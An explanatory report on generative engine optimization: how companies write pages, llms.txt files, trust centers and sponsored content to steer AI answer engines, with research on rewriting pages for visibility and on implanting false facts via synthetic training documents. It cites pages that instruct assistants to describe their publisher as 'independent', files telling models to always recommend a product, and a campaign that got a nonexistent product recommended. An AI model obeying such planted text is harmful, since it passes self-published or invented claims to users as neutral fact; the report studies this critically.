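# Corporate content written for AI answer engines and its effect on model beliefs

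## Answer engines, company claims and model beliefs

An answer engine searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes one answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT works this way when it searches, as do Perplexity and the AI Overviews and AI Mode features of Google Search. Companies now write pages with these systems in mind, and on some of those pages they describe their own security and safety. These descriptions are self-published claims, meaning claims that a company makes about itself in text it wrote or paid for. An independent source is one that neither the company nor anyone it pays controls.

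Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager asks ChatGPT whether a software vendor encrypts customer data. The answer is yes, with TLS 1.2 or higher in transit and AES-256 at rest, and it links to the vendor's own security page. (TLS protects data moving between computers, and AES-256 is a standard cipher, used here for stored data.) The vendor is invented, but the wording is ordinary. Adobe's *Security overview of AI Assistant* gives the same specifications for a real product. The manager still doesn't know who holds the keys, whether the backups are encrypted the same way, or whether anyone outside the vendor has checked its claims.

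Some vendors host this exchange themselves. Drata's *Trust Center AI Search* describes a tool for trust centers, the web pages where companies list their security controls, certificates and policies for customers. A visitor can type "How do you encrypt customer data?" and, if the vendor has switched on the AI mode, get a direct answer drawn from the trust center's content. The visitor can easily tell that this answer comes from the vendor. The source of a claim is often less obvious in a general assistant, partly because the claim can enter the answer in two ways.

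### Context and weights

ChatGPT may have searched, found the vendor's page and taken the specifications from it. The page was then part of the context, the text a model reads while writing an answer. Or ChatGPT may have answered without searching, because OpenAI had trained the model on text that included the vendor's claim or many similar claims by other vendors. The answer then came from the weights, the numbers set during training that store what a model can say without searching. Google mentions both uses in its guide for website owners, saying that its generative search models use public, crawlable pages to learn patterns and to ground their responses.

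Changes to a vendor's claims reach answers faster through the context than through the model's weights. If the vendor edits its page, answers can use the new wording once a search engine has crawled the page again, and if the vendor deletes the claim, later searches stop finding it. The weights change only when a developer trains the model further or replaces it. A claim typically takes months to enter the weights, and it can stay there long after the vendor has corrected the page. An answer based on a retrieved page also usually gives the purchasing manager a link to the source, while a claim from the weights reads like general knowledge and has no link.

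Claims a model learns in training also tend to withstand challenges better than claims it reads in its prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared these routes, among other methods, by giving false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The prompts used the most convincing of 20 versions of each fact. The training used 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. With either method, the unchallenged model used the false fact in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps away from it. When the model was told to distrust what it had learned, or debated a second model for four turns, it often abandoned the prompted claims but kept most of the trained ones. The exceptions were trained claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

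A vendor's encryption claim doesn't conflict with anything a model already believes, so in that respect it should be easy to implant. But hardly any company could arrange 40,000 documents about one fact, and the researchers' prompts were instructions to the model, not web pages it happened to retrieve. The experiment is good evidence that the two routes differ in persistence, but at best indirect evidence of how ordinary company pages affect a commercial model's weights.

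The routes also mix, because the weights influence what a model searches for. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. In 21 of them, the first search included a brand that the user had not typed. Brands included in those searches appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is tiny, and saved memories could account for some of the names. Still, a brand name that the user didn't supply most likely came from the weights, and a reader couldn't tell this from a link under the final answer.

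### From a question to a cited answer

An answer engine first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. Without a search, the answer comes from the model's weights and whatever is already in the conversation.

If the engine does search, it rewrites the question. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically turns it into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results and may then send narrower ones. Google uses a similar technique, called query fan-out, which sends several related queries at once. Rijo reports that Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI, which sells AI search analytics, studied 5 million such queries from April 2026 and found 2.1 per prompt for ChatGPT, 1.4 for Perplexity and 6.8 for Grok. The purchasing manager's question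 might become the vendor's name plus "encryption at rest", which is much closer to how a vendor's security team writes than to how a buyer talks.

Retrieval comes next, the step in which the engine finds and selects pages. A page has to be eligible. For Google's AI features it must be in the search index and able to appear with a snippet, and for ChatGPT the site has to admit OpenAI's search crawler. Then the engine ranks what it found. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" meant to favor relevant and reliable information, without listing them; Google relies on its core search ranking. Only the top of that ranking goes into the model's context. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the last step as a formula:

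(Y, C) = g(q, π(R)₁:ₖ, u, e, t, ε)

Y is the answer and C is the set of citations. Both depend on the question q, the first k of the ranked pages π(R), the user's situation u (language, location, history), the engine e, the time t and a random term ε. A page ranked below k has no influence on the answer, however good it is. Because of ε, the same question can produce a different answer a minute later.

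Martinez points out that an answer engine can paraphrase a source without linking to it, or link to a source it didn't use. In Mohanadasan's sample, ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved. Some citations are also wrong. When Liu and colleagues checked four answer engines in 2023, 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are long out of date, but OpenAI still warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and to rely on an authoritative one when accuracy matters.

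This advice is circular for the purchasing manager, because the authoritative source on a vendor's encryption appears to be the vendor. An accurate citation shows that the vendor made the claim, but the manager wanted to know whether the claim is true.

### Model belief and calibration

A model belief here means a claim to which a model's answers give high probability across rewordings of the question. It is a stored belief if it comes from the weights and an answer-time belief if it depends on retrieved pages. Testers look for stored beliefs by switching search off and asking the same question in many ways. With search on, they also have to repeat each wording, since the engine may retrieve other pages the next time.

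The word assumes nothing about consciousness, conviction or understanding. Whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense remains a subject of debate, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges; that benchmark for honesty likewise identifies beliefs by consistency across related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the philosophical question open and ask whether the concept earns its keep as a predictor. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The authors then tried to explain all 16 responses by one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a their model is

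logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants for each prompt. If a model's behavior were incoherent, no single z could do the job. For highly capable models it did the job well. Predictions of responses the authors had held back ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

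Smolin and Wilder also found that the probabilities a capable model states are fairly good measurements of z, so asking a model for a percentage is a reasonable start. But none of their cases involved companies, and they saw beliefs shift while a model reasoned, which is one reason to distinguish stored beliefs from answer-time beliefs. A single percentage also may not show how fragile a belief is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stability of a claim as the share of other propositions, among those the model does not disbelieve, that leave the claim's probability above the threshold for belief. A model could assign 90% to two vendors' encryption claims, yet its probability for one of them could drop sharply when a data breach is mentioned.

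The 90% should be judged by its calibration, meaning how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that each of 100 vendors encrypts its backups. The model is calibrated on this question if about 90 of them do, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 do, even though "yes" was the right answer for most of them. A single answer cannot show whether the model is calibrated. Checking requires finding out what the 100 vendors actually do, as distinct from what the industry says, and much of that practice is not public.

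### From SEO to GEO

Companies have long shaped their pages to rank high in search engines' lists of links, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). Answer engines make those lists less important. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and found that users clicked a conventional result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes that this doesn't prove the summaries caused the difference.

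Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and Google announced its Search Generative Experience that May. In a paper that November, Pranjal Aggarwal and five co-authors called such systems "generative engines" and coined the term generative engine optimization (GEO). They reported that rewriting pages already in the model's context increased their visibility by up to about 40%. GEO now means changing or placing content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. Marketers also sell it as answer engine optimization. Rijo notes that HubSpot, a marketing software company, has offered a tool under that name since April 2026, for $50 a month. Google tells site owners in its guide that ordinary SEO practice still applies and that many of the suggested "hacks" do nothing in its search engine.

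Answer engines have a large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Google, as EconoTimes reports, counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and more than 1 billion of AI Mode in June 2026, with an undisclosed overlap. These totals aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because they are monthly and many people see an AI Overview without asking for one. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's search-like queries are roughly a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports that this figure counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and adds that traffic data differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About four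 in ten used chatbots to search for information, and six in ten read AI summaries in search results.

Business buyers are the people most likely to ask about encryption, and surveys differ on how much they use AI. Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One* reports that 94% use AI in the buying process, and that they named generative AI as a leading source of information twice as often as any other. MarketingProfs' *Where B2B Buyers Begin When Researching Software* covers a January 2026 survey of 556 software buyers, in which 48% said they turn to Google first and 20% to AI tools, though 55% use AI tools to compare products. The surveys asked different questions, so both can be right. Even the lower figures mean that buyers use AI assistants in a good share of software purchases.

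### How much a company's word should count

The vendor is best placed to answer the purchasing manager's question because its engineers configured the encryption, but it also gains the most from a favorable answer. The market research firm IDC (2026) argues that vendors will answer yes to a question like "Do you encrypt data at rest?" whether or not the control holds up under pressure. It also observes that sales pages use "SOC 2 compliant" for two quite different audit results. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and a Type I report covers a single day while a Type II report covers a period of months. IDC sells its own AI system, Quanta. After listing five questions to ask any AI vendor, IDC answers them for Quanta, admits the conflict of interest and tells readers to verify its answers as they would anyone else's.

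Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the right amount of trust depends on. The odds that a vendor encrypts its backups, after it has said so, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

Pr(vendor says so | it does) / Pr(vendor says so | it doesn't)

In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 vendors encrypt their backups. If 95% of those 70 say so publicly and only 10% of the other 30 make the same claim, a vendor's claim should raise the model's confidence that the vendor encrypts its backups from 70% to about 96%. If 80% of the other 30 make it, the same sentence on the same kind of page should raise that confidence to only about 73%. These percentages are made up. The real ones would have to come from comparing what companies publish with what they do, and there is little evidence of that kind, far less than there is on which pages an answer engine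 retrieves. It is therefore unclear how much a company's own claims should change a model's beliefs, since the company knows the most and also has the most to gain.

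## What companies publish for language models to read

The simplest thing a company can write for an answer engine is a question-and-answer page, where it guesses what buyers will ask and gives its preferred replies. Salmanoglu (2026), in *The AI-Native Trust Center*, answers eight such questions for Orbiq, a company that sells trust centers. One is whether enterprise teams can get a trust center for "NDA-gating, AI search, and multi-product environments", and the reply begins with "Yes." The question's wording is more like the queries that answer engines send to a search index than the way most people talk.

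*Citation frustration part III*, a guide for brands by the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to write "clear, factual content without hedging language." This is odd advice for security claims, where the hedge is often the useful part. "We encrypt customer data" is easier to quote than "we encrypt customer data in our main database, but not yet in older backups," although a buyer needs to know about the backups.

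Companies can also add structured data, which are labels in a page's code that present facts to software in fixed fields. In Salmanoglu's sample, the labels give the name, version, date and access level of a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Salmanoglu interprets the research as showing that such markup has almost no effect on citations, and so recommends it only for correctness. Google says its AI features don't require structured data.

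Some companies address AI assistants directly on brand fact pages. The food safety software company Andy (2026) has one with "official information" for assistants. Mackman's *AI Instructions and Information* tells assistants to describe SEOCompare, a site that compares AI search agencies, as "independent", and adds that the publisher has verified everything on the page. An assistant that complied would make a self-published claim read like a third party's description. Twenty-First Digital's *The New Essential* recommends linking such a page from the site's footer and says "we can confirm it works", but the agency promotes this tactic.

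### llms.txt

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI lab Answer.AI, proposed the llms.txt file in September 2024. Web pages surround their information with menus, ads and scripts, and a model's context can hold only so much text, so Howard suggested that sites offer a short plain-text guide. *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024, revised August 2026) requires only that the file have a title. After the title, a site can add a summary, background notes and lists of links with short descriptions. Agents can skip the links in a section called "Optional" when space is limited. Howard expected agents to consult the file while helping a user and thought it would matter less for training.

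Companies mainly use llms.txt files for software documentation. In *LLMs.txt*, the compliance company OneTrust promises that AI tools supporting the file will check it before answering questions about the company's programming interface, and will avoid outdated or invented answers. webhosting.today (2026) found that the hosting company GoDaddy uses its file to point assistants to its prices.

Estimates of llms.txt adoption depend heavily on which sites researchers count. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) requested the file from about 4.9 million sites and got a text file from 11.72%. webhosting.today found it on 110 of 589 hosting companies' sites, or 19%. Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026) reports 28% for sites that use the analytics tool from Ahrefs, a search marketing company, and calls this an upper bound because those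 site owners know more than most about search.

Many companies never decided to publish these files, which their website software generated for them. Of the 584,107 files that Common Crawl examined, 68% came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone generated 41%. More than a fifth contained no links in the proposed format, although the file is meant to list links. Only 102 contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention competitors. Common Crawl searched for set phrases and will have missed some, but overt attempts to steer models seem to be rare.

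There is also little sign that answer engines read the files. Linehan checked the server logs and found that 97% of the files received no requests at all in May 2026. The other 3% received about 22,000 requests:

| Who requested the file | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| AI agents and the services that support them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers collecting training data | 5.3% |
| Assistants fetching a page for a user | 2.5% |
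| AI search crawlers | 1.1% |
| Everyone else, mainly marketing tools and general crawlers | about 80% |

Even these numbers are generous, because a bot can fetch a file without using it. AI bots also made no requests for llms.txt on sites that lacked one, so they don't seem to go looking for it. A single site's log, published as *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI crawlers fetched dejan.ai's robots.txt 1,150 times*, shows the same crawlers fetching llms.txt four times in the summer of 2026. (A site uses robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Reed Smith's guide describes llms.txt as similar, but it blocks nothing.)

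Google has given mixed guidance on llms.txt. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google added a note to its guide for site owners explaining that Google Search ignores the file, so it neither helps nor harms a site there. Yet Lighthouse, the Chrome team's tool for testing websites, checks for the file, and Google's *llms.txt* warns that agents may spend longer working out a site's structure without it. According to Linehan, John Mueller of Google told a critic that the file is "not done for search" and called it a "temporary crutch" for coding tools. The logs are fairly consistent with his description, since Anthropic's coding agent requested the file more often than any AI search crawler did.

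There is good evidence that llms.txt hardly mattered for retrieval in mid-2026, but its effect through training is harder to judge. In a July experiment, Common Crawl added more than half a million of these files to its web archive, a common source of training text. Their inclusion doesn't show whether any of their claims end up in a model's weights.

### Trust centers for a buyer's agent

Trust center providers write for a more specific reader, the AI agent that a buyer uses to carry out a security review of a vendor. Conveyor's *Introducing the First Trust Center Built for the AI Age* (2026) describes how its version works. The buyer connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to the trust center through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data, and logs in with a work email address. The agent downloads the documents the buyer is allowed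 to see and asks the vendor's own AI agent follow-up questions. It then applies the buyer's risk policy, writes a report and moves on to the next vendor. Conveyor suggests running these reviews weekly instead of once a year. Confidential documents still require the same approvals and nondisclosure agreements.

Regulation may push vendors in this direction. Conveyor quotes a rule from FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, that requires compatible trust centers to let software access all certification data. Conveyor, which sells a way to comply, says the first deadlines fall on January 1, 2027.

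Orbiq's design, as Salmanoglu describes it, has four files for agents. The first is an llms.txt guide, and the second explains how to log in. The other two list the available material, one as text and one as structured data. They cover public documents, FAQ entries, the knowledge base and subprocessors (other companies that handle customers' data for the vendor). An agent must answer each question with "yes", "no", "partial" or "insufficient", and tie the answer to a particular version of a document. If no document supports an answer, the agent should return "insufficient" and name the document to request.

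This is a real improvement on a marketing page. A buyer can open the cited document, and an agent that follows the rules can't invent a SOC 2 report that the vendor never had. But a citation to a document is only as good as the document, and a trust center mixes quite different kinds:

| Item | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | An outside certification body | The vendor's security management passed an audit, within a stated scope |
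| SOC 2 report | An outside auditor, except for the vendor's description of its system and its formal assertion about it | The auditor's opinion of the controls, on one day or over a period |
| Penetration-test report | Usually an outside testing firm | Which flaws testers found in the systems the vendor opened to them |
| Statement of applicability | The vendor | Which ISO 27001 controls the vendor says it applies |
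| Policies, subprocessor list and FAQ entries | The vendor | What the vendor says it does or requires |
| Replies from the trust center's agent | A model working from the vendor's material | What that material contains, if the model read it correctly |

Even the outside documents aren't fully independent, because the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. They still deserve more weight than an FAQ entry, since an auditor has examined evidence and signed the result.

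Orbiq's published samples don't help an agent make this distinction. The answer format records a document's title, version, access level and date, but has no field for its author. The sample markup for the ISO certificate doesn't name the body that issued it. An agent could therefore cite an auditor's report and the vendor's own policy in the same form. The sample llms.txt also tells agents to answer "using ONLY the evidence in this trust center." This guards against made-up answers, but an agent that followed it would leave out a recent data breach reported only in the news.

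Salmanoglu recommends keeping penetration-test results and most other compliance documents private, and the sample ISO certificate is also restricted. A buyer's agent can read them with the right login. ChatGPT generally can't when it searches the open web on behalf of the hospital's purchasing manager, so the manager would get an answer based mostly on public material, which is largely the vendor's own account of itself.

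Both descriptions come from companies selling the product. They are evidence that agent-readable trust centers are on the market, but they give little information about how many buyers use them or how well the agents perform.

### Lists, press releases and sponsored articles

A company can also present its claims in a format that readers associate with independent reviewers. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms and put itself first in all of them, according to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*.

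Many software companies publish "best" lists that rank themselves first. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, examined Google results for 250 "best software" searches. For 169 of them, or 67.6%, the results included a list whose publisher had ranked itself number one. Almost all of these companies wrote about themselves in the third person. Some companies ranked themselves lower, such as DoorLoop, which put itself seventh on a list of software for managing rental properties.

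In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray, a search consultant, dated 184 such pages from 146 brands by the month each first drew search traffic, and found that their number rose sharply in 2025. Ray's explanation is that few companies used to publish such openly biased pages. That left a data void, a question with so little written about it online that a few new pages can supply the whole answer. Ray also found that Google's AI Overviews often cite a list without recommending its publisher, so the tactic can backfire.

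Google has tried to discourage the genre. In January 2026, according to Ray, it demoted many of the sites that relied on it. Southern (2026), in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*, reports that Google's marketing account told marketing chiefs in November to stop making "top 10" lists. The lists have survived so far. Rijo (2026), in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*, describes a study by the analyst Kevin Indig that still found listicles on 55.1% of top-10 result pages.

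Companies pay wire services to distribute their press releases to news and finance sites. In June 2026 the financial site Morningstar carried a release in which Everything-PR announced its own ranking of 100 people who shape AI engines' answers. The release has a Morningstar web address, so a model that rates sources mainly by domain could easily fail to detect that the claims are self-published.

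Some publishers now sell advertisers visibility in AI answers. Ponsford (2026), in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, reports on a Press Gazette event at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said that human visitors see time.com as usual while bots get a stripped-down text version. Time now produces branded content for advertisers and routes it to the bot version. It is also working on a data product that it won't publish on the web, which Howard described as "just marketing to the bots." Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said the company was talking to partners about why its articles do well in AI answers. Future launched a service called Optic in February to help advertisers benefit from its brands' prominence in those answers. Forbes makes a similar offer, and its chief innovation officer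 told Digiday that publishers are selling "visibility within the AI knowledge ecosystem."

Part of the sales pitch relies on a questionable figure. Isabel Perry of the marketing company Dept told the Cannes audience that 84% of AI citations are to publishers. The figure appears to come from Muck Rack, a PR software company, which found that 84% of citations were to "earned media", meaning coverage that a company didn't pay for, and only 27% were to journalism. Neither percentage is good evidence of how often AI cites sponsored articles, which companies do pay for.

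In *Marketing to the machines*, Purcell (2026) objects that the technology is nothing special. Purcell co-founded Man of Many, a publisher that competes for the same advertisers, and turned on its text versions for AI crawlers in an afternoon with a setting in Cloudflare's software. Purcell sees nothing wrong with giving a crawler the same article in another format, but regards content served only to machines as cloaking, a practice Google has long penalized. Readers who see "sponsored by" above an article on time.com can discount it, but if the bots' version lacks that label, neither the model nor anyone who reads its answer can do the same.

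### How a GEO agency works

Agencies that place this content start from the questions whose AI answers they want to influence. Wang Dingtao, an official at a digital culture industry alliance in Beijing, describes the usual procedure in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), whose title means roughly "the information contest behind one AI recommendation".

1. The agency and client choose the AI platforms to target, such as DeepSeek or Doubao.
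2. They draw up keywords for the brand and for its industry, then narrower phrases about functions, specifications, uses and advantages.
3. The agency goes through the client's website, press releases and other brand material.
4. It plans the new content and decides where to place it.
5. It asks the AI platforms the chosen questions again and compares the answers with those from before the campaign.

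An agency has basically done its job if the client's brand was absent from a model's answers before and now appears with the intended description. Clients also check whether the description is positive and whether the brand still appears when the question is reworded.

An employee of one agency told the newspaper that the agency uses two main channels. Paid placements on trade and local news sites cost more, but the agency believes models give established media more weight. Accounts on the big web portals are cheaper and suit high-volume posting and material that news sites would reject. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford major advertising campaigns. Health products are also popular, because margins are high and industry standards are weak.

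US marketers do similar things. The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* describes companies supplying chatbots with large amounts of specific information and concentrating on sites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Quora. Seer Interactive's *What Is AI Saying About Your Brand?* advises clients to write a "brand canon", a list of facts, claims and things the brand wants to be known for, and to compare AI answers with it. This can catch errors, but because the company writes the canon, a correct answer that contradicts a flattering claim would also look like a problem to fix.

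The before-and-after test is also weak evidence because AI answers vary so much. Purcell cites a test by the market research firm SparkToro, in which 600 volunteers ran 2,961 prompts. Two runs of the same prompt had less than a 1 in 100 chance of producing the same list of brands. Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers whatever the agency does. If the agency asks one question once before the campaign and once after it, the brand will go from absent to present with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. With five separate questions, the chance of at least one such apparent success is 1 − 0.84⁵, about 58%. A convincing test would repeat every question many times and include similar brands that had no campaign.

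Some campaigns work. In a case that came to light around China's consumer rights day in March 2026, someone entered a nonexistent smart bracelet into a GEO system, which generated and published several promotional articles. Some AI platforms then included the bracelet in their recommendations. This can't be explained by chance, since no assistant would otherwise have known the product's name. However, a made-up product name is an extreme data void, while much more has been written about an established vendor's encryption.

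### How much of this text is machine-written

The bracelet's articles came from a machine, and so does a growing part of ordinary corporate writing. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analyzed 537,413 corporate press releases, among other texts. They didn't try to label individual documents, which is unreliable. Instead they treated the whole collection as a mixture,

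(1 − α) · H + α · M

where H is the pattern of word use in human writing, M is the pattern in model-written text, and α is the share that fits the data best. By late 2024, α had reached up to 24% for press releases. The data end in September of that year, so the share in 2026 is probably higher.

A more recent but much cruder figure comes from Common Crawl's study of llms.txt, which found traces of a chatbot in 1.43% of the files, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". This counts only files whose publishers left such traces in, so it is a poor estimate of how many were written with a chatbot.

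A company can check a model's draft as carefully as an employee's, but many similar machine-written pages can mislead a later model that treats them as separate sources. In the Beijing Youth Daily article, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, calls this "synthetic consensus", in which models help write pages, other models retrieve or train on them, and copies of one claim begin to look like broad agreement. If ten vendors use the same model to draft a paragraph about encryption, the paragraphs will probably sound alike whether or not the vendors' systems are similar.

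## Experiments on rewriting pages to gain visibility

A software vendor that wants ChatGPT to make more use of its security page could add a statistic, quote an expert or have a model polish the prose. Researchers have tested edits like these since 2023. They usually put a fixed set of pages in a model's context, rewrite one page and compare the answers before and after. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare generative engine optimization (GEO) methods. It shows fairly cleanly how a model uses pages it already has, but not whether an answer engine would have found the page. It also involves no training, so it can't show what ends up in a model's weights.

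### The experiment behind "up to 40%"

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term GEO in their paper *GEO*, which also contains the field's most quoted number. They collected 10,000 questions and kept 1,000 for the final test. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and told it to answer from those pages alone, with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it and generated the answer again. They tried nine rewriting strategies and sampled five answers each time to reduce noise.

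An answer engine doesn't produce a simple ranking, so the researchers needed a new measure of visibility. Their main one is position-adjusted word count, the share of an answer's words that cite a given page, with less weight for later sentences. For a page c it is

score(c) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The upper sum runs over the sentences s that cite c, and the lower sum over all sentences. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer and n is the number of sentences. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100%.

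If an answer has five equally long sentences, each citing a different page, every page gets 20% on a plain word count. After the adjustment for position, the page cited in the first sentence gets 28.7%, the one in the third gets 19.2% and the one in the last gets 12.9%.

These are the average scores in the experiment:

| Rewriting strategy | Position-adjusted share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
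| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% |

The "up to 40%" figure comes from the row for quotations. The page's share rose from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of its starting share. In the five-sentence example, a page would gain slightly more than that by moving from the third sentence to the first. An appendix table showing the spread across five runs has slightly different averages, 19.8% and 27.1%, for a gain of 37%.

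Martinez complains that people often wrongly treat this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The page was in the model's context both times, so the experiment couldn't measure any change in its chance of being retrieved. The experiment also didn't involve any readers, so the extra weight for early sentences is an assumption about what people notice. The researchers repeated the test on Perplexity with 200 questions and found smaller gains in this measure, but they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

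The strategies also didn't require the additions to be true. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" into an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The paper describes no check of such figures. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, point out that the prompt for adding statistics permits hypothetical data. They used that prompt to rewrite descriptions of 80 fictional products, and an automated checker flagged all 80 for numbers that the products' specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention." It flagged only 6 of the 320 descriptions written with four other methods. Human reviewers agreed with the checker on a sample of 50. A vendor that used this prompt could easily publish a security page full of figures that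 nobody had measured.

### More subjects, smaller gains

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same strategies and two of its own on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of the six subject areas involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and the other three involved answering questions from web pages, news articles and debates. The study measured how many places earlier an answer cited a page after the rewrite.

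With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area showed a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendation. (The 54 is the paper's own count, but its results table has ten methods and six areas, which makes 60.) With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no combination showed a significant improvement. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the 2023 experiment, moved pages down by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 places for debates.

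The most successful method was putting a summary in the style of an llms.txt file at the top of the page. It moved pages up by an average of 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, but 61.0% of the retail pages stayed where they were, 26.2% moved up and 12.8% moved down. AI crawlers rarely fetch this kind of summary as a separate file, but it had a small effect when it was in the text the model read.

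Puerto and colleagues also moved the page to the top of the model's context without changing its text. This gained it 2.77 places in retail and between 0.70 and 1.89 places in the other areas. The comparison somewhat favors position over rewriting, because any company can rewrite a page, but it would need completely successful SEO to get first place. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the order in which an engine presents pages to the model matters more than their style.

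Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two experiments to the measures used, since a page can get more words in an answer without the answer citing it any earlier. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and documents, so the choice of measure may not be the whole explanation. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the position-adjusted scores reported by Aggarwal and colleagues were already evidence of weak effects on citation order. This is less convincing, because those scores rose almost as much as the plain word counts.

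Neither measure quite matches what the vendor should care about, which is mainly whether the answer repeats its claim. If the hospital's purchasing manager asks whether the vendor encrypts customer data, the answer may need only one sentence. A page could also get a large share of an answer that describes its claims as unverified, so visibility in these experiments is not evidence that the model believes those claims.

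### When the engine has to find the page

Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test how their rewrites affected search rankings. They thought the effect would probably be small, because the rewrites changed a page's text but not its domain name or the links pointing to it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) by building a complete answer engine over 171,003 web pages and running 2,700 queries through it.

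The engine first selects 100 passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores text by the words it shares with the query. A language model then reorders the passages and keeps ten. GPT-5-mini uses those ten to write an answer with citations. For each query, the researchers chose a page that had reached the final ten, rewrote it without using the query, put it back in the collection and ran the search again.

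They tested ten methods, including AutoGEO, which comes from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). AutoGEO extracts rules about what kinds of text an engine prefers and rewrites pages to fit them. According to Martinez, its reported average gain in visibility was 35.99% when the page was one of five already in the context. It did much worse once the engine had to find the page:

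| What the researchers rewrote | In the top 20 after retrieval | In the final ten | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body text, AutoGEO only | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Titles, descriptions, headings and markup, average | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both, average | 67% | 75% | 48% |

The losses occur partly because rewriting can remove the words people search for. A model asked to sound more technical replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", which few people search for. AutoGEO also made pages much longer, so the words that matched the query made up a smaller share of the text.

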